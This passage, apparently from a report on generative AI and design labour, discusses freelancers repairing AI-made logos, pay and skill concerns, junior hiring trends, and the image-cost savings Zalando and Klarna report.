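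In *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) scored the tasks in four kinds of freelance work separately for changes in how people work and for threats to their income, then surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20. All four kinds scored high for change but lower for threats to income, partly because freelancers spend many unpaid hours on tasks such as finding clients, where AI can also save time. The freelancers said their tasks had changed and competition had increased. None of the four kinds of work was design, but a Kenyan illustrator who writes proposals for Upwork clients could save unpaid time in the same way.

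### What it is like to repair AI-made pictures

Some designers already repair AI-generated work, as expected under the shift claim. Lisa Carstens, a freelance designer in Spain, spends much of the day fixing logos that start-ups and individuals tried to make with AI, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *Humans Are Being Hired to Make AI Slop Look Less Sloppy* (2025). TechSpot reports that Carstens used to do mostly ordinary design projects.

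Some of the logos need little repair, but others need redrawing completely, and the clients want the new version to match the outlines of the AI one. According to dev.ua, this often takes longer than designing a logo from scratch. A designer starting from scratch can choose simple shapes that still look clear on a business card, rather than having to make the odd curves and uneven gaps of a generated outline work. Carstens also has to be tactful, so that the clients don't feel like idiots.

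Many freelancers told NBC News that fixing AI output tends to pay less than their usual work. Freelancers interviewed for *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) also say that clients pay less for checking and correcting AI output than they used to pay for original work. That study is still in progress and isn't specific to design, and its main examples are writing, translation and software.

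Rajpal gives two reasons for the lower pay. Clients think almost anyone can correct a draft, although finding a mistake in something that looks finished can take considerable skill. Rajpal also cites an experiment which found that people pay less for work done with AI, even when its quality is the same, because they think the worker put in less effort.

A lower fee doesn't always mean lower hourly pay. In a hypothetical example, a designer charges $300 for a new logo that takes six hours, or $50 an hour, and a client offers $150 to repair an AI-generated one. If the repair takes one hour, the designer earns three times the usual rate. If the designer has to redraw the whole logo in eight hours, the rate falls to about $19. Designers who look at the file before quoting can avoid the worst of these jobs, but only if they can afford to turn them down.

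Repair work can be dull even when the pay is acceptable. In *Design roles are changing*, published in June 2026, May (2026) shared a letter from an anonymous creative whose work increasingly arrived half-made. The job was now to tidy the type, fix the spacing and make the result look as if a person had cared. "The money's fine, mostly," the creative wrote, but they felt like a "correction service" and worried about getting slower at having ideas. According to May, the response on LinkedIn and Instagram showed that many others were in the same position.

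A Bangladeshi designer said that many clients now generate an idea with AI and send it as the brief, which the designer then redoes in their own way. This may help, because a generated picture shows more of what a client means by "something warm" than the words do, and the designer still draws the final version. It becomes a problem when the client treats the picture as nearly finished and expects to pay less.

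These accounts are the most direct evidence on the quality of the jobs that design work is shifting towards, but they come from very few people. They support Crabapple's prediction of dull, badly paid correction work better than Adobe's picture of designers who spend more time on direction and judgement. But journalists can find repair work easily because clients see and describe it, and it makes a better story than an art director spending an extra hour a day choosing between concepts.

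It is also unclear whether repair adds to designers' work or replaces it. A start-up that would once have paid $1,000 for a logo may now pay $200 to have one corrected. Another that would never have hired a designer may discover after a failed attempt that it needs one. Carstens seems to have both kinds of client, and only the second increases the total amount of paid work.

Rajpal expects AI to take over much of the repair work too. A designer who has spent several years on repairs could then lose that work without having kept up the skills needed for other work.

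### Keeping skills and training beginners

The loss of practice worries employers too. D&AD's *AI & Creativity Report 2026* (2026) draws on conversations with 197 creative leaders, including agency founders, creative directors and lecturers. They came from 30 countries, and the conversations totalled 82 hours, or about 25 minutes each, according to Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives* (2026). Shutterstock Studios, which sponsored the report, said at a preview that half of the respondents already saw a growing "skill atrophy", according to an attendee's account, *D&AD Festival 2026* (2026).

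D&AD argues that juniors learn judgement by repeatedly doing layouts, first drafts and mock-ups, and that AI now does much of this work. A junior who can generate thirty plausible posters in an hour may never learn why most of them are bad. D&AD recommends redesigning junior jobs around criticism and cultural knowledge.

That advice assumes people can learn to judge layouts without making many. This may be partly true, since film critics can judge films without having directed any, but designers also have to fix the work they judge. The festival designer can see that a heron leaves no room for the title, probably from having squeezed titles into bad spaces before.

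Young people are becoming scarcer in British agencies. Employees aged 25 or under made up 11.8 percent of staff at the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising's member agencies in the latest count, down from 17.4 percent three years earlier, according to institute figures quoted by Creative Boom. In American advertising and public relations, the share of jobs held by people aged 20 to 24 fell from 10.5 percent in 2019 to 6.5 percent in 2024.

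AI probably isn't the main cause. The American figures start three years before image generators became public, and both sets of figures cover account managers and media buyers as well as designers. D&AD also mentions mergers and cost-cutting, and only 8 percent of British agencies directly blame AI for staff cuts. Agencies have reasons to understate AI's effect, since admitting it would upset employees and invite clients to ask for a discount. Even so, 8 percent doesn't suggest that AI is replacing staff generally.

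The number of people who want graphic design jobs may be growing. Adobe estimates that about twelve million American adults are training to become creative professionals, roughly three times the number of current professionals and students of creative subjects combined. Three-quarters of them consider AI very important to their plans. The estimate comes from an online survey of people's intentions, and most of the twelve million will presumably never look for a design job. But there are about 16,000 openings a year for graphic designers, so a tiny fraction of this group would be enough to increase competition for entry-level work.

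D&AD also reports that 70 percent of agencies haven't changed what they charge, although AI has made their work faster, and says the gain has passed to clients. The 70 percent figure isn't enough to establish who gained, because that depends on how each agency charges. If an agency bills by the hour, a campaign that takes 78 hours instead of 100 costs the client 22 percent less at the same hourly rate. An agency with a fixed fee keeps the saving, unless the client demands more versions for the same money.

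### Image costs at Zalando and Klarna

Clients are a better source than agencies on how much spending on design has fallen. Two European companies have published figures, though both had reasons to make AI look successful.

Zalando, an online fashion retailer, told Reuters in May 2025 that generative AI had cut its image production costs by 90 percent and that producing images took three or four days instead of six to eight weeks. According to The Star's *Zalando uses AI to speed up marketing campaigns, cut costs* (2025), around 70 percent of its editorial campaign images were AI-generated in the last quarter of 2024. Matthias Haase, who runs the company's content production, said customers engaged more with the AI content because it was newer and more relevant, not because it was better than human work.

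The old costs were mostly for photography. Zalando's *Evolution in Action* (2026) describes how its discount business, Lounge, had to ship clothes to a studio, cast models and book studio time, which took 15 days even when everything went well. Most of the money Zalando saved would therefore probably have gone to photographers, models, stylists and studio owners. A graphic designer who adds a headline to the picture may hardly be affected.

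A later statement allows a rough estimate of the effect on conventional photography. Zalando's co-chief executive said that AI now generated more than 90 percent of its content, and that the company produced 70 percent more content than a year before without higher costs, according to FashionUnited's *Zalando fully embraces AI*. Suppose that it used to make 100 pictures, 30 of them without AI. It would now make 170, of which at most 17 would be made without AI. The number of conventional pictures would have fallen by at least 43 percent while total output grew by 70 percent. (The two statements may define content differently, so this is only an illustration.)

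Zalando says some of its creative staff now start with a generic AI picture and revise it until it meets the brand's standard, as the shift claim predicts. In another interview, Haase compares AI to Photoshop and says human judgement remains essential. The company's savings and output figures don't show whether it employs more or fewer of these people than before.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, gave a more detailed breakdown in 2024. Finextra's *AI helps Klarna cut marketing agency spend by 25%* lists these changes:

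| | Klarna's figure |
|---|---|
| Image production | $6 million less |
| Outside suppliers, including translation, production and social media agencies | 25% less, saving $4 million a year |
| Time to produce an image | from six weeks to seven days |
| Images made with AI in the first quarter of 2024 | more than 1,000 |

The two savings add up to $10 million, which is Digiday's figure for Klarna's yearly saving on marketing from AI, so the total doesn't seem to include a separate saving on the company's own marketing staff. The $4 million includes savings on translators, so not all of it came from people who make pictures.

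Klarna's savings on images probably came mostly from custom photography and production, although its marketing chief said that AI had removed the need for stock imagery, according to ThePrint. The company said it saved $1.5 million on images in the first quarter, or roughly $1,500 for each picture it generated, and ordinary stock pictures cost far less than that. Klarna also used the AI tools Topaz Gigapixel and Photoroom for final adjustments. Its seven-day image production process included checks of quality, brand consistency and legal compliance, some of which people presumably still did.

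*Klarna's AI Savings* (Wayt, 2024) later reported that Klarna's sales and marketing expenses fell by 16 percent, or about $31 million, to $161 million in the first nine months of 2024. Over nine months, the claimed AI savings would be $7.5 million, or about a quarter of that fall, so other cuts must explain the rest. Savings on images alone would be about 15 percent of the fall.

Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2024) reported in December that it had confidentially filed for a listing the month before, and that analysts valued it at about $14.6 billion, down from $45.6 billion in 2021. Klarna therefore had a strong incentive to tell investors that AI was cutting its costs. Using AI to make images probably did save money, but little of it went back to the people who used to make them. According to Digiday, Klarna was putting the savings into areas such as paid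 media, or advertising space.
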